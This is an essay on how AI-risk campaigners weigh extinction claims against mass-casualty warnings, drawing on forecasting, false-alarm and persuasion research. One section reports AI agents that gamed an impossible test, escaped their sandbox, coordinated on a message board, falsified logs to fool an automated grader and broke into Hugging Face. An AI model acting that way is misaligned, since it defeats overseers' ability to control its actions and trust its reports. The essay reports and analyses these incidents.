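One failed forecast halves the listener's trust, and a second would reduce it to 11 percent. Trust would have risen to 80 percent if the first forecast had come true. On these numbers, a reliable campaign gains from making dated forecasts because trust in it averages 70 percent afterwards, while trust in an unreliable campaign falls to an average of 45 percent.

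A campaign that forecasts extinction can't gain trust by being right, because nobody would be left to trust it. The only dated extinction forecasts that people will ever see resolved are the ones that fail.

A campaign loses less if its claim states a probability. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. Suppose the chance is exactly 10 percent if he is reliable and almost zero if he isn't. The probability of surviving the decade is then 90 percent if he is reliable and nearly 100 percent if he isn't, so survival would be weak evidence against him. An extinction claim with no date can't be tested this way, because survivors would see the same thing in any given year whether or not the campaign was reliable.

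| The campaign's claim | What the listener sees | Trust, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster by a certain date | The disaster happens, with survivors | 80% |
| A disaster by a certain date | No disaster | 30% |
| A 10% chance of extinction within ten years | Ten years without extinction | 57% |
| Extinction, with no date | No extinction so far | 60% |

Listeners may still distrust a campaign that gives no date for the disaster if it never commits to anything checkable. The campaign can earn trust by correctly forecasting smaller events that would come before the disaster, such as an AI system breaking out of a test.

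### What false alarms do to people

Forecasters issue so many weather warnings that researchers can measure the effect of false alarms. About 75 percent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a study of the south-eastern United States. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared areas with different false-alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more, other things being equal.

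Survey results are less consistent. *Cry Wolf Effect?* uses four surveys covering 4,162 people and finds that residents overestimated how accurate warnings were. The actual rate of false alarms in their county did not predict whether they took shelter. An earlier survey had found that it did, although its respondents were no better at judging the rate. Casualty figures are stronger evidence than self-reported behaviour, but a comparison between areas can't fully rule out that other differences between them explain the result.

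*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) avoids that problem with a laboratory experiment. Participants played an official deciding each night whether to salt a town's roads. They saw a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, and the researchers varied how often the aid recommended salt on nights that turned out too warm for ice. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the experiment had 354 participants and found a significant "cry wolf" effect of moderate size. People were more likely to trust and follow a warning that included a probability. Campaigners therefore have a reason to avoid flat predictions, since a person who heard "30 percent" has less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens.

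A campaigner can't use the tornado figures to estimate how much support a campaign will lose after one failed forecast. Tornado warnings come from the same office many times a year, and each one applies to one area and proves right or wrong within about an hour. Taking shelter requires little time or effort. A campaign's claim may take decades to resolve, and acting on it can cost an industry billions. Most listeners will never hear enough false alarms from one campaign to work out a rate.

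Campaigners are worse off than weather forecasters in two ways. A quarter of tornado warnings are followed by a tornado, which reminds people why the warnings exist, while campaigners against catastrophic risks rarely get such a reminder. Campaigners also have opponents who will repeat their least accurate forecast for as long as it is useful, whereas it is nobody's job to remind the public of false tornado warnings.

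### Ehrlich's famines

Critics of environmentalism used such a forecast by Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who later helped assess nuclear winter, for more than fifty years. He opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The book sold more than 2 million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* over 20 times, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. By the 1971 revised edition, he had changed the date to "the 1970s and 1980s".

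Ehrlich (1968) also predicted in *The Population Bomb* that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. Critics could check these predictions, and the death rate kept falling. Like Roger Hallam's claim of six billion deaths, these were predictions of mass casualties rather than extinction, but that did not protect either man from criticism.

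Ehrlich conceded little. In a letter to the New York Times, quoted in Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism*, he cited a 2004 United Nations report and said that conservatively 200 million people had starved since 1968. Over 36 years that is about 5.6 million deaths a year, a little over half the minimum yearly toll he had forecast for the 1970s. The figure also reflects continuing hunger, whereas he had forecast that hunger would get much worse. In 2023 he wrote that he had made some mistakes "but no basic ones", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), a hostile article published after his death.

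Ehrlich's defenders have a better argument. Pearls and Irritations' *The population has exploded* replies that he meant the book as a caution, that famine was already happening when he wrote it, and that nobody in 1967 foresaw how far the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops and fertiliser, would raise the food supply. He badly underestimated how many people farmers could feed, but he was nearly right about population growth. He expected the population to double by 2005, and Afflictor's *Paul Ehrlich was not subtle* puts him six years out.

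Ehrlich could have warned people without saying what "will" happen. Afflictor quotes him explaining that he "expressed more certainty" to get people to do something. He therefore chose to accept the risk that a failed forecast brings, and the uncertainty of the future is a weak excuse.

Some of the damage fell on other causes. When the CBS programme *60 Minutes* interviewed Ehrlich about the loss of wildlife, more than half a century after the book, many people ridiculed it for giving him airtime. Noahpinion's *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong* agrees that he had discredited himself but argues that people should still listen to warnings about environmental catastrophe. This is right, because the number of people who starved in the 1970s is no evidence of how many species are in decline. The ridicule shows that many listeners judge a warning by who gives it. Scientific institutions were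 more forgiving. Ehrlich won a MacArthur "genius" award in 1990 and joined the Royal Society in 2012.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 became a standard example of crying wolf about AI, although the company had predicted very little. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues a piece of text. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it published a small version and held back the full one because people might use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others or automate spam. The company called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

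Many news reports reduced this to an AI that was "too dangerous to release". Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity or of withholding work that others needed to check. In August two recent graduates published a re-creation of the model. OpenAI released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, and the world did not noticeably change afterward.

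OpenAI's defenders can reply that it meant to practise caution before it was essential, and that the nine-month delay did little harm. Much better models later made it cheap to produce fake reviews, phishing emails and spam in bulk. On that view, the company correctly predicted the kind of harm but expected it from too early a model.

OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible, without mentioning deaths or giving a date. By the earlier calculation, it should have lost no trust when nothing happened. But critics remember it forecasting that GPT-2 would be a disaster. Writing "could" therefore protects a campaigner less than the calculation suggests, because people who summarise the warning may leave that word out. OpenAI probably made this worse by withholding the model, since people infer from a company's actions how dangerous it thinks something is.

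### When a warning prevents the disaster

If a town salts its roads because of a warning and nobody crashes, the lack of crashes doesn't show that the warning was wrong, because the salt may have prevented them. The road-salting experiment avoided this problem by scoring the advice against the temperature, which salt doesn't change. A campaign warns of a disaster in order to prevent it, so its forecast fails if people listen, and there is usually no similarly independent measure to judge the warning by.

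A fair judgment of such a case depends on what the campaigner said would happen without action. "Millions will die unless governments do X" predicts deaths only if governments don't do X. If they do X and nobody dies, the forecast has neither failed nor been confirmed, and the listener's trust should stay roughly where it was. Critics can reasonably ask for evidence that X made the difference, for example that the harm declined most where people acted most.

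Ehrlich can't use this defence. He said that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so even if the Green Revolution had been a direct response to his book, it would have proved him wrong. OpenAI has only a slightly better case. People had the chance to misuse GPT-2 after it was re-created and then released in full, but little harm seems to have followed. Holding the model back therefore explains the lack of harm only if people used those nine months to prepare.

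The defence is also too convenient if campaigners raise it only afterwards. Someone who states the condition in advance risks being wrong if governments ignore the advice and nothing happens, and that risk makes the forecast worth listening to.

### Declared wrong in 2025

In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his post with approval. Sacks said doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. He said the leading models were instead performing about equally well, and their makers kept overtaking each other. He expected this competition to keep power spread out, but said things could change.

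Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* described "a collective waking up amongst the AI doomers", prompted mainly by disappointment with GPT-5. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants more work on AI safety, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that claims of human-level AI within two or three years drowned out calmer forecasts and made the AI companies more powerful, because governments came to believe in the technology. If he is right, a warning that names a date can do harm before that date arrives.

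Sacks was premature, because the forecasts he was presumably thinking of had not yet come due. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, put the take-off about two years ahead, so rival companies could be closely matched in 2025 whether or not it was right. They could not stay closely matched once a take-off had begun, so his observation would count for more in 2028. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) treats that scenario and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as claims that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. The book's title gives a condition but no date, so here, as with GPT-2, readers inferred a more definite forecast than the one they were given.

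The people Sacks had in mind were not persuaded. In interviews for MIT Technology Review, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others explained why they were still worried (*The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Obsolete). Sceptics had made bad forecasts too. In its review of predictions for 2025, The Argument found that people whose dislike of AI led them to expect no economic effect from it had done badly.

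### What the break-ins changed

The argument changed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his Indian Express column, *Why Hugging Face hack should make you worry more about AI*, Kevin Roose wrote that he first considered the break-in bad but probably not catastrophic. Nobody had died, and the damage could be repaired. He became much more worried when OpenAI and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their reports.

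The agents were supposed to solve security puzzles without internet access, but some of the puzzles were impossible. The agents found a flaw that let them reach the internet, set up a message board and used it to look for ways round the problem. On 8 July they discovered how to cheat. Hundreds of them then tried to hide the evidence from an automated grader, including by falsifying logs. Three days later they attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn more about the grader. One agent considered whether the plan was ethical and within its task, but most went ahead.

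The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* lists further cases. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its agents, and Meta disclosed one by its own. OpenAI's agents also attacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a code repository that programmers across the industry use. The article treats these incidents as ending the case for dismissing the danger.

Sacks's claim that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function" now looks wrong. People set the agents' original task, but nobody told them to investigate the grader or forge logs. The incidents also weaken his hope that competition will keep people safe, since agents from three rival companies got out. They don't show that any one company is gaining a lead over the others, so that part of his argument stands.

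In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins blames the alarm for the damage. He argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, that they followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators uncritically accepted the industry's account of how powerful its products are. He is right that people drew conclusions too early. At first they wrongly thought the agents had gone to Hugging Face to steal answers. The evidence is also limited. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that METR and Redwood had six days' access to limited records and did not examine a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. But poor restrictions explain only how the agents got out, not why they falsified logs, and campaigners had warned that companies might fail to restrict their agents properly.

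The incidents show that groups of agents can pursue aims nobody gave them, work together and hide what they are doing, and that a leading company can fail to notice for weeks. But they leave open whether such agents could kill anyone or would want to, and whether they could keep going once their makers tried to stop them.

This evidence supports a step that the extinction and mass-casualty claims share, which is losing control of AI. Suppose someone puts the chance of that at 10 percent, and thinks half of such cases would kill millions of people and a tenth would kill everyone. If the break-ins lead them to raise the 10 percent to 20, their estimate for mass death by this route rises from 5 to 10 percent and their estimate for extinction from 1 to 2 percent. Both double, so extinction is still only a fifth as likely. The break-ins are not evidence about other routes to mass death, such as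 pathogens, where the trial with novices found no significant effect.

Campaigners could easily lose the credit they gained. The Nation reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the break-in, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody can check that figure because there is no agreed scale. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, said that people in the industry earnestly believed AI could cause human extinction by the end of the decade. Although he said "could", if humanity survives to 2031, his critics will probably treat the claim as a failed prediction, as they did with the warnings about GPT-2.

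### When a rebuttal spreads

A critic who shows that a hazard wouldn't kill everyone has not shown that it wouldn't kill hundreds of millions. People still move from one to the other. The science writer John Horgan describes a case in Scientific American's *Are We Too Afraid of Nuclear Weapons?* When he raised the danger of nuclear war at a conference, the environmentalist Stewart Brand answered that people had exaggerated it and that humanity would bounce back, as Hiroshima and Nagasaki had. Horgan agreed that some visions of nuclear Armageddon were overdone. But he pointed out that a single Hiroshima-sized bomb over Manhattan would kill about 263,000 people, according to an online calculator, and that a survivable war is hardly a reason to relax. (Another participant thought that Brand had expressed himself badly and was mainly defending nuclear power.)

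Brand's reply works only against someone whose objection to nuclear war depends on extinction. A campaigner who had led with the 263,000 deaths would not have given him the chance to make it.

Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *“Top 10” reasons*, suggest that a plainly false argument may also lead listeners to decide that the speaker doesn't know what he is talking about and is probably wrong about the rest. They describe an experiment in which the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three strong arguments for a new exam or nine specious ones. Students who would soon have to take the exam found the three strong arguments more persuasive, while those who thought it was ten years off were more persuaded by the nine. People with a stake in the matter, such as legislators who must vote on a bill or companies that must obey it, are therefore the most likely to hold a claim they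 think is false against a campaign. If they believe a critic has refuted its extinction claim, the campaign is worse off with them than if it had never made the claim.

### Does adding smaller harms weaken the message?

Campaigners who take this advice and add smaller harms to their message have the opposite worry, that "it could kill everyone, and it also makes spam" sounds less serious than the first half alone. Psychologists call this argument dilution, which happens when people average the points they hear instead of adding them up. Someone who rates the severity of one harm at 10 and another at 4 gets 14 by adding but 7 by averaging.

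*The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 Americans, who rated a drug's side effects as more severe when the minor ones were left out. In one experiment, participants listened to a real antidepressant commercial, and those who heard a version without three minor side effects rated the drug's side effects as more severe than those who heard the full version. The average effect across the experiments was 0.285 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen only the major side effects would give a higher rating than one who had seen the full list about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the list made no difference.

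Adding weaker reasons makes real appeals less persuasive too. Weaver and colleagues showed some smokers ten reasons to quit from a US government health campaign and others only the two strongest. Those who saw only two were more inclined to quit (5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.90). The study included only 34 smokers, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, but a similar test with reasons to vote gave the same result among 107 students.

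The effect has limits. In *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024), adding three clearly weak arguments for a health check, such as a free video, to one strong argument reduced support from 3.56 to 3.11 on a five-point scale, but adding three moderately strong ones raised it to 4.07. Obermaier and Koch also used topics that participants had little reason to care about, and always put the strong argument last. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, report that people average the parts of a package when they judge it by itself but add them up when they compare two packages side by side.

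A warning that AI could kill ten million people probably strengthens a warning of extinction, because most listeners would surely think it at least moderately serious. Warnings about deepfakes and spam are more likely to dilute it. Sivanathan and Kakkar found that the dilution disappeared when they printed a drug's major side effects in large red type and the minor ones in small black type. A campaign can presumably do something similar by putting one claim in the headline and the rest in the small print.

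However, the weak argument in these experiments is the one that the audience finds weak, and in the tests of messages about AI, that was extinction. Adding extinction to a message about jobs may therefore weaken it. No experiment has tested either combination with AI, so for now campaigners have to guess from experiments about side effects and swimming pools.

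## Should campaigners who expect extinction say so first?

Some campaigners believe that AI will probably kill everyone. Experiments on drug side effects can't settle whether they may keep that belief to themselves while they talk about jobs or bioweapons, because that is partly a question of honesty. Several well-known campaigners argue that anyone who expects extinction should say so at the start.

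One of them is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill all humans. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, Soares gives four reasons for raising extinction directly. He argues that hiding one's main concern is dishonest and people notice, that people respond better to frank talk, that remedies for smaller harms don't solve the problem, and that there may be too little time to introduce the risk of extinction gradually.

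The appeal to honesty would hold even if a campaign lost support by being frank. The claim that frankness would be better received is a prediction, and listeners could prove it wrong. The point about remedies concerns laws and would matter however listeners reacted.

### How listeners respond to a frank speaker

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. They will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if campaigners sound ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if campaigners present it as an obvious and serious threat. He uses "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the real problem, which a speaker can do politely. For example, a campaigner can tell a senator that the two of them don't have to agree to work together where their interests overlap.

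Soares's favourite evidence is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing they said was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe humanity out, and that this could start within three years.

The guests had clearly misjudged this listener. But the official believed in the danger before anyone spoke, so the story doesn't show that a confident speaker persuades people. A commenter on the essay similarly argued that the story is evidence about which beliefs are well received, not about how to express them.

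The response to the book before publication is better evidence. Soares and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public.

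People can also endorse a book without accepting the claim in its title. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, made the qualified statement. He was sceptical that the present course would lead to extinction but thought that the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. So campaigners who make a frank extinction claim can win support for their remedy from someone who doesn't accept the claim.

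Another commenter warned that confidence can also backfire, because listeners feel misunderstood when a speaker treats as obvious something they have never considered or already reject. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He had in mind people who argue with colleagues about whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent and forget that both sides consider the race to superintelligence reckless. But people who give the lower figure may not agree on what to demand. One of them thought that a badly designed halt could make matters much worse, and cited the Iranian leftists who campaigned against the Shah without knowing what would follow him.

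Soares had also advised the drafters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, to name the threat of extinction and propose rules to match. A friend who helped draft the bill took the veto as a sign that this advice was wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought instead that the message had failed to get through. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He could see why, because people who expect extinction usually ask for stronger measures than annual reports.

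Soares concedes that the veto fits both views. Other reactions to the bill fit his view less well. Yann LeCun and Zoe Lofgren attacked it as a product of fears about existential risk, so some opponents understood the sponsors' motive and disliked it. When a commenter asked who would have switched to supporting a stronger version, Soares named nobody. He recalls telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for public debate.

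By September 2026, many listeners had already heard the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. If a campaigner opens with jobs, listeners may now ask about extinction anyway, and the campaigner will need a truthful answer.

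### Would remedies for smaller harms help?

Soares argues that the measures needed to address deepfakes, or even AI-assisted bioterrorism, are quite different from those that would stop companies from building superintelligence. He sees some overlap, but thinks governments are extremely unlikely to arrive at an adequate response by accident while addressing something else. People alarmed about a smaller harm may also lose interest once they get the measures they asked for.

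The table lists several concerns, a plausible remedy for each, and that remedy's likely effect on the danger from an AI system that people can't control.

| Concern | Remedy that might satisfy it | Effect on the danger from an uncontrollable system |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Retraining and unemployment benefits | None |
| Children's use of chatbots | Age checks and limits on companion apps | None |
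| A local data centre | Refusing permission for the site | Some delay, if the company can't build elsewhere |
| AI-assisted pathogens | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Closes one route by which it could kill people |
| An uncontrollable system that kills millions | Independent tests, limits on training or a halt | The same as if the campaign had warned of extinction |

The last row matters most for the choice between extinction and mass casualties, because the remedy depends more on the cause of a disaster than on its size. Soares's examples of softer messages, such as terrorists, job losses and data centres' water use, all change the cause as well as the size. So his argument is strong against leading with jobs or bioweapons, but weak against a warning that people could lose control of AI and that millions could die. The size may still affect how much people would give up. A worldwide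 halt might seem excessive to someone who expects a million deaths, but not to someone who expects everyone to die.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, shares the worry about remedies. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he expects a popular movement to drop extinction in favour of causes that attract supporters, such as data-centre moratoriums. Soares would respond by telling the public about extinction, but Leicht would rather not build a popular movement, because he thinks a badly run one could squander the credibility of experts and the public's vague support for regulation.

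### Recruiting people on other grounds

The case for starting with a smaller claim rests largely on the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues and by Social Change Lab, in which extinction came last. The technology founder who compared PauseAI's 300-person march with local campaigns against data centres also argues that lobbyists win the disputes nobody notices, while politicians give way in disputes that could lose them an election. On this theory, campaigners can win a law against a visible harm first, and the law can then expand.

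The founder cites, among other examples, the British schoolgirl Molly Russell. After she died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material Instagram had shown her, and a coroner partly blamed online content. Britain then passed the Online Safety Act, whose regulator can extend its codes without a new law. In America, anger over Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data led California to pass a privacy law that about twenty states have copied. The founder hopes disputes over chatbots and data centres will similarly lead to testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, which could also help with the largest dangers, but calls this overlap the least proven part of the argument.

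In these examples, laws expanded within their original subject. The Online Safety Act now covers chatbots, but it still regulates what people see online and doesn't limit how powerful a model a company may train. California passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, in the same session as a law on companion chatbots, but they were separate bills, and SB 53 didn't have to grow out of the chatbot law.

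A PauseAI organiser has described giving up the hope that people recruited on other issues would come to worry about extinction. The organiser had expected them to be like vegans, who may give up meat for the environment and later come to share the moral concern for animals. But recruiting people on other issues was harder than expected. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material and got no response. Media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention.

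After thinking about it for about a year, the organiser concluded that extinction should be central to everything PauseAI does. The group still protests about specific events. When it accused Google DeepMind of breaking promises made at a summit in Seoul, for example, its signs, speeches and comic sketch all presented extinction as a major reason to care.

This is a rare first-hand account of trying the gradual approach, but it doesn't test the organiser's original idea. Because the artists never joined, PauseAI couldn't find out whether they would have come to share its concern about extinction. They may have ignored the posts because they wanted control over their own work, while PauseAI was offering a pause in AI development. An appeal based on extinction might have done no better with them.

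Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI's American branch, told Transformer for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people who worry about AI for many different reasons, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. That condition largely answers Soares's objection about remedies, because a member who joins out of fear for her job still supports a pause. But she might leave if the government protected her job in some other way.

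Leading with extinction also turns some people away. One commenter on the founder's post thought the risk of extinction massively overblown but was seriously worried about smaller harms from AI, and said most of their acquaintances felt the same. They would join a movement that cared about harms people can already see, but not one focused solely on extinction, partly because they thought it would help AI companies hype their products. Another reader asked which harms they meant and what measures they wanted. The answer matters because such a person could be a useful ally in a campaign for independent testing but probably not in one for a worldwide ban.

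### Could the claim provoke violence?

Critics also blame extinction claims for an attack in April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Soares and Yudkowsky's book, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The man had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

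Transformer answers that climate campaigners have described existential stakes for decades without the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. It suggests that political organising gives angry people something better to do. One attack can't show how often a message radicalises people, and a warning of mass deaths could radicalise them too. Someone who thinks violence would be justified to save everyone might well think the same about saving ten million people. Campaigners can explicitly reject violence whichever claim they lead with.

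### Compromises

Some campaigners prefer to talk about "catastrophic" risk. In one forum discussion, a participant said that avoiding catastrophe sounds far more plausible than avoiding extinction and doesn't require winning an argument about whether anyone would survive. They admitted that the word may not make people feel how large the danger is. Another participant replied that the word obscures the point, since it also covers a bank that loses $500 million. Under California's SB 53, for example, financial damage alone can meet the definition.

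The first participant answered that an AI system unable to cause a loss on that scale probably couldn't end humanity either. That is a reasonable claim about ability, but it is little help in predicting behaviour. A system might cause no trouble until it could take over, so a lack of smaller catastrophes would be poor evidence of safety.

A campaign can avoid the ambiguity by giving a number of deaths, which can't be confused with a bank's losses. Another forum user suggested explaining in detail how AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of 1 percent, or about 80 million deaths if that means 1 percent of the world's population. They thought governments would respond with institutions, rules and research funding, some of which would also help prevent extinction. But whether the response helped prevent extinction would depend on which examples the campaign chose.

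Another compromise is to make different claims to different audiences. ControlAI shows legislators what experts have said about extinction but advises its supporters to start with whatever already concerns their friends. A writer who signs as Gabe, and who has co-written with Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, distrusts this sort of practice. In *On lies and liars*, he warns that when someone says different things to different people, anyone listening to them is "getting lied to". He adds that such speakers may not feel dishonest, because they are only emphasising different parts of what they believe. He recommends holding important conversations in public.

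This is too strict if the versions are consistent. A campaigner can check by asking whether either audience would feel deceived if it read the other's leaflet. A minister who learned that ControlAI's supporters also talk about jobs would probably not mind, but parents who had signed a petition about chatbots might mind a great deal if they learned its organisers mainly wanted to halt AI development.

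A joint statement can present several harms to all its readers at once. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, took this approach in its October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A short preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control to national security and "even" human extinction. The statement then calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably.

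The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* named extinction and left the remedy open, whereas the later statement commits its signatories to a remedy but lets them disagree about the harm. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. Its condition of public support suggests that safety was not the only concern. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and controllable, people could still object to losing their work or their say in how society is run.

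The October statement suits campaigners who expect extinction, because its proposed remedy fits that danger and its preamble mentions extinction. But readers can't tell how many signatories fear extinction.

### Is it dishonest to leave extinction out?

In October 2023 Leahy and Gabe, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, attacked people who think AI progress should stop but consider this politically impossible. These people promote something milder without saying what they would prefer. Leahy and Gabe argued that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the motive. They also thought it was bad strategy, because each person who keeps quiet makes those who speak up look more extreme.

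Leahy and Gabe's main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to match its safeguards to what its models can do. They accused supporters of such policies of privately believing that all progress should stop. Some readers disputed this. One said they had never hidden their view that slower development would be safer, but thought it costly and politically difficult. Another put the overall risk at about 35 percent and thought that well-designed policies of this kind, enforced by a regulator, could bring it below 5 percent. Someone who believes that can support the policies without hiding their views. Leahy and Gabe relied partly on private conversations, which readers could not check.

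In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ took a middle position. She had once held a very similar view, and she still agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest. But since moving to Washington she had become more sympathetic to people who work with government, and talk of lying and cowardice seemed wrong to her.

Gabe later defined a lie as communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. The researchers Huppert and Levine, quoted by Chicago Booth, similarly define dishonesty as "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others", which can include dodging a question. These definitions rightly focus on what the listener ends up believing. But Gabe accepts that his also covers honest misunderstandings, so a lie in his sense doesn't require intent to deceive.

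A campaigner who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 30 percent, and regards this as the main reason to act, would clearly be lying if she said she didn't expect AI to threaten humanity's survival.

Suppose instead that she campaigns against AI-assisted bioweapons and never mentions extinction. People usually assume that the reason a campaigner gives is her main one, and that she will be satisfied once the government deals with it. If she actually wants to halt AI development, her omission misleads supporters about the campaign's aim, which would probably have affected their decision to join. This holds even if every sentence she writes is true, and even though nobody expects a leaflet to contain all of its author's opinions.

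If a campaigner starts with bioweapons and explains her fear of extinction ten minutes later, she leaves no false impression. She would leave one if she waited until people had signed or donated. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that communicates AI risk to the public, thinks campaigners should take "side roads" through people's worries about children and data centres. He also says openly that extinction is his main concern, so Soares's charge of dishonesty doesn't apply to him, although Soares could still think the side roads are too slow.

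A campaigner who fears that AI could kill everyone can mislead listeners by saying only that it could kill millions. If AI could kill everyone, the smaller claim is true, but listeners normally expect a speaker to make the strongest relevant claim she believes, a convention that the philosopher Paul Grice described in his work on conversation. Someone who says that some of the guests have left implies that others are still there. Similarly, the campaigner implies that she expects survivors. She can avoid this by saying, "AI could kill millions of people, and possibly everyone," which starts with the claim that is easier to support and still states her greatest fear.

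A campaigner also fails this test if she says AI will kill everyone but only thinks it might. If she privately puts the chance at 10 percent, she misleads people about her beliefs and, by her own estimate, about the risk. Paul Ehrlich admitted something similar when he said he had expressed more certainty to get people to act. An advocate who expects superintelligence in thirty years but tells legislators to expect it in five misleads them too.

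Soares and Yudkowsky pass this test if they believe their title, as they appear to. A supporter who puts the risk at 25 percent but repeats the title as fact fails it. One commenter on Soares's essay who rejects the title proposed a position that such supporters could state with equal confidence: there is a real danger to humanity's existence, and society should be doing more about it. Leahy and Gabe's own model press release says only that there is more than a 10 percent chance that we will all die.

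Candour also includes being open about who is campaigning. Critics of Leahy and Gabe's post complained that ControlAI, which was then campaigning against responsible scaling policies, named nobody on its website. ControlAI soon updated the site to identify its director, Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Leahy's company. One reader defended anonymous campaigning, saying it can protect people from unfair retaliation. A government adviser who keeps quiet about extinction for fear of losing her job could offer the same defence.

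### What would settle the argument?

Parts of this dispute are factual. Researchers could follow people who join a campaign because of jobs or chatbots and ask a year later whether they now worry about extinction. They could also test whether legislators trust a frank speaker more, and trace whether laws on smaller harms lead to limits on the most powerful systems. Nobody has good evidence on any of these questions yet, so both sides rely heavily on anecdotes.

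Better evidence would not settle the ethical disagreement. Leahy and Gabe say campaigners should be honest even if, as far as they can tell, honesty makes disaster more likely. Someone who judges actions only by their results would conceal a belief if that saved enough lives. In practice the two positions are closer than they sound, because Leahy and Gabe also think concealment usually does more damage than people expect.

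People can also agree on the facts and the ethics but disagree about how political change happens. One commenter on Soares's essay thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, even though it fell far short of what was necessary. Soares thought the bill taught legislators to believe that annual safety reports could deal with the problem. The British abolitionists' experience offers some support for seeking partial measures first, since they won a ban on the slave trade in 1807 and the abolition of slavery itself about three decades later. But their campaign began in 1787, and as Transformer points out, that pace would be too slow for anyone who expects human-level AI soon.

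Soares sees the shortage of time as a reason to name extinction now. If only a few years remain, a campaign can't lead people through a series of smaller issues first. But it also doesn't have time to wait for the public to act on the extinction warning, which has so far motivated people least. A short deadline is a reason to choose whichever claim would lead to binding limits soonest, and that could be a warning of mass deaths from AI that nobody can control.
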